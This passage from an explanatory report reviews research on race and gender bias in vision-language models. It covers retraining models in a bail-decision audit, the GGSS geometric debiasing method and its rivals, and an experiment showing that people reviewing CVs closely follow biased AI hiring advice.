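Basu and colleagues tried to make the models in their bail audit more accurate in two ways. First, they searched 12,788 past cases for the three most similar to the current one and added the facts of those cases to the prompt. It is unclear whether the prompt also included the judges' decisions.

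Second, they fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on past cases and the judges' decisions. During this training they left the vision encoder unchanged and masked the image so that the models would learn from the facts of the case and not the faces. In the final version they combined both methods and used a keyword search to label each case by type of offence, such as homicide or narcotics.

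| Model | Original accuracy | Three past cases added | Fine-tuned | Both | Both, with offence labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.96% | 58.10% | 40.62% | 65.92% | 68.03% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 48.08% | 52.40% | 72.44% | 74.27% | 75.72% |
| Idefics3 | 46.79% | 56.96% | 56.78% | 69.70% | 72.74% |
| InternVL3.5 | 58.10% | 65.26% | 65.88% | 68.18% | 68.52% |

The best result, 75.72%, is about 13 points better than granting bail to everyone. Based on the published rates, LLaVA-NeXT originally denied bail to about 72% of the people judges had released, and the final version denied it to about 17%. Roughly three in ten of the final version's denials still contradicted the judge.

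None of this shows that the model became fairer. An overall accuracy of 76% could mean 76% for every group, or 85% for one and 67% for another of the same size. The differences between race and gender groups in this audit were small before retraining, so there was little measured bias to remove. In one case, fine-tuning raised InternVL3.5's accuracy by almost 8 points while the gap in negative likelihood ratio between white men and white women grew from 0.05 to 0.07, although a change that small could be chance.

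Accuracy here also means agreement with judges. If judges treat one group more harshly, a model can become more accurate by copying them.

Masking the image during retraining should prevent the models from learning new links between faces and bail decisions, but it does not remove associations they already had. Basu and colleagues attached the mugshots again for testing and report no test of the retrained models without them, so the face could still have influenced the answers. The researchers advise against using the models in real cases yet.

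### Changing how the model represents a face

Most debiasing methods target models like CLIP, and researchers have adapted fewer to models that generate text. One established approach is to retrain a model on more balanced data, often with counterfactual images added. If the training data include images of the same kitchen with a man and with a woman, the kitchen no longer helps the model predict gender.

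Newer methods try to avoid retraining the model. *GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the 480 face-swapped photographs from FOCUS to measure how a model's visual tokens change when only the apparent race or gender changes. The main directions of change form what the paper calls a bias subspace, with four directions for five racial groups and one for two genders.

When the model later receives a new picture, the method calculates for each visual token $h$ a target direction $t$ from which it has removed these components. It then turns the token towards that target without changing its length:

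$$h'=\|h\|\;\text{Slerp}\!\left(\frac{h}{\|h\|},\,t;\,\alpha g\right).$$

Slerp moves from one direction to another along an arc. The token stays the same when $\alpha g$ is 0 and reaches the target when $\alpha g$ is 1. The researchers choose the overall strength $\alpha$, and $g$ is higher for tokens with a strong demographic signal, so a patch of face should change more than a patch of wall.

The researchers tested four open models on three tasks. Two came from REFLECT: the salary and education questions and the forced choice about income. In the third, each model named the occupation of people pictured as nurses, and the researchers compared how often it correctly identified men and women as nurses. They measured the models' general ability with MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images.

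| Model | Nurse gap before | Nurse gap after | Average change in bias, all tasks | Change in MMStar accuracy (race / gender correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 42.5 points | 12.5 points | −55% | −0.4 / −0.3 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 60.0 | 2.5 | −90% | +0.5 / −0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 62.5 | 5.0 | −80% | +0.4 / −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.0 | 17.5 | −60% | +0.1 / +0.6 |

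Bias fell a lot and general ability barely changed. But the nurse gaps are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests the test used 40 pictures of each gender, and FOCUS has only eight original photographs of nurses. The researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ using the same tests they report, which could make the results look better than they should. When they chose $\alpha$ using some of the people and tested it on others, bias still fell every time.

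Sun and colleagues compared their method with ten others they had adapted from older kinds of model. One version of the BendVLM method eliminated Pixtral's preference in the income choice and its nurse gap. But it also cut Pixtral's accuracy on MMStar, a test of ability, from 54% to 7% or less, so a bias score is useful only alongside such a test.

GGSS reduced bias the most on average across the four models. But LEACE, an older method that erases a concept from a model's vectors, cut bias by about 71% on Pixtral, compared with 55% for GGSS. On Qwen3-VL, LEACE cut bias by only 26%.

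Adding a fairness instruction to the prompt is much simpler, but the results were inconsistent. In one case it raised LLaVA-Vicuna's bias on the salary and education questions by 85%, though that model had started with the least bias of the four. An employer who adds "do not discriminate" to a prompt should therefore test whether it reduces bias.

At the strength that reduced bias most, the correction also made the models much worse at reporting the targeted trait when a user asked for it, which is a problem for a blind person who wants a description. At half strength, Qwen3-VL's accuracy at recognizing race stayed within 4 points of the original, and the method still achieved 55% of the bias reduction on the multiple-choice task.

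*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) looks for "social neurons" that respond to traits such as gender or age and adjusts only those, reportedly without harming general performance. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) shifts the model's internal representation of a picture towards different social groups and combines the results, so that no single group's stereotype dominates the answer.

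The GGSS tests cover perceived race and gender, but not age, weight or attractiveness. In these tests, models guessed about strangers without a CV or case file. Sun and colleagues warn that a lower benchmark score does not mean a model is fair. Before an employer could rely on GGSS, it would need to be tested with something like PopResume.

### Human review of biased advice

Employers often leave the final decision to a person, and laws such as the EU AI Act rely partly on human oversight. Human review corrects a model's bias only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 US participants recruited online.

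In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and the CVs of five men and choose three to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Names and memberships in groups such as a Black student union signalled race.

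Because participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often white candidates were the majority of those chosen. They used eight high-status occupations, such as construction manager, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper.

Each participant first chose candidates without advice, then completed three more scenarios, in random order, with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured white candidates about as often as real language models had in a simulation, or favoured the other group to the same degree. Some participants saw bias that matched common stereotypes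 and others saw the reverse. After exclusions, including some scenarios with an error in the recommendations, 1,526 scenarios remained.

| Advice | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
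| Moderately favours the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, they followed it closely, up to about 90% of the time, whichever racial group it favored. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations.

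If 90.4% of choices have a white majority, participants select about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, a selection ratio of 0.58. Even moderate bias in high-status jobs gives a ratio of 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold.

Participants who rated the advice unimportant still followed it in some conditions. Severe bias that contradicted stereotypes changed their choices by 49.3% on average, while severe bias that matched stereotypes changed them by only 4%, perhaps because people recognise a familiar bias more easily and resist it. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference. These analyses were exploratory, and participants rated the advice only after making their choices.

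The researchers tested only one safeguard, an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to estimate how strongly someone links racial groups with high or low status. Some employers use such tests in bias training. When participants took the test before choosing candidates, their choices were less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, for example, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%.

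The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The shift was in which candidates people preferred for high-status and low-status jobs, averaged over all kinds of advice, so it doesn't show that people relied less on the AI. If the advice already favoured Black candidates for a high-status job, the same shift would move people closer to the advice. Taking the test may also have led some participants to guess what the study was about.

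The experiment made the AI's advice easy to follow. The four main candidates were equally qualified and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, so following its advice never meant choosing a weaker candidate. People might resist advice to reject a clearly better applicant. Professional recruiters with more time might also behave differently from online participants, although recruiters often have to choose quickly between similar candidates.

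Wilson and colleagues used only text CVs and simulated advice. If a CV included a portrait, the reviewer and the model would both see the face, and the reviewer's reaction to it could strengthen or counteract the model's bias. Testing this would require showing reviewers the same CV and recommendation with different faces.
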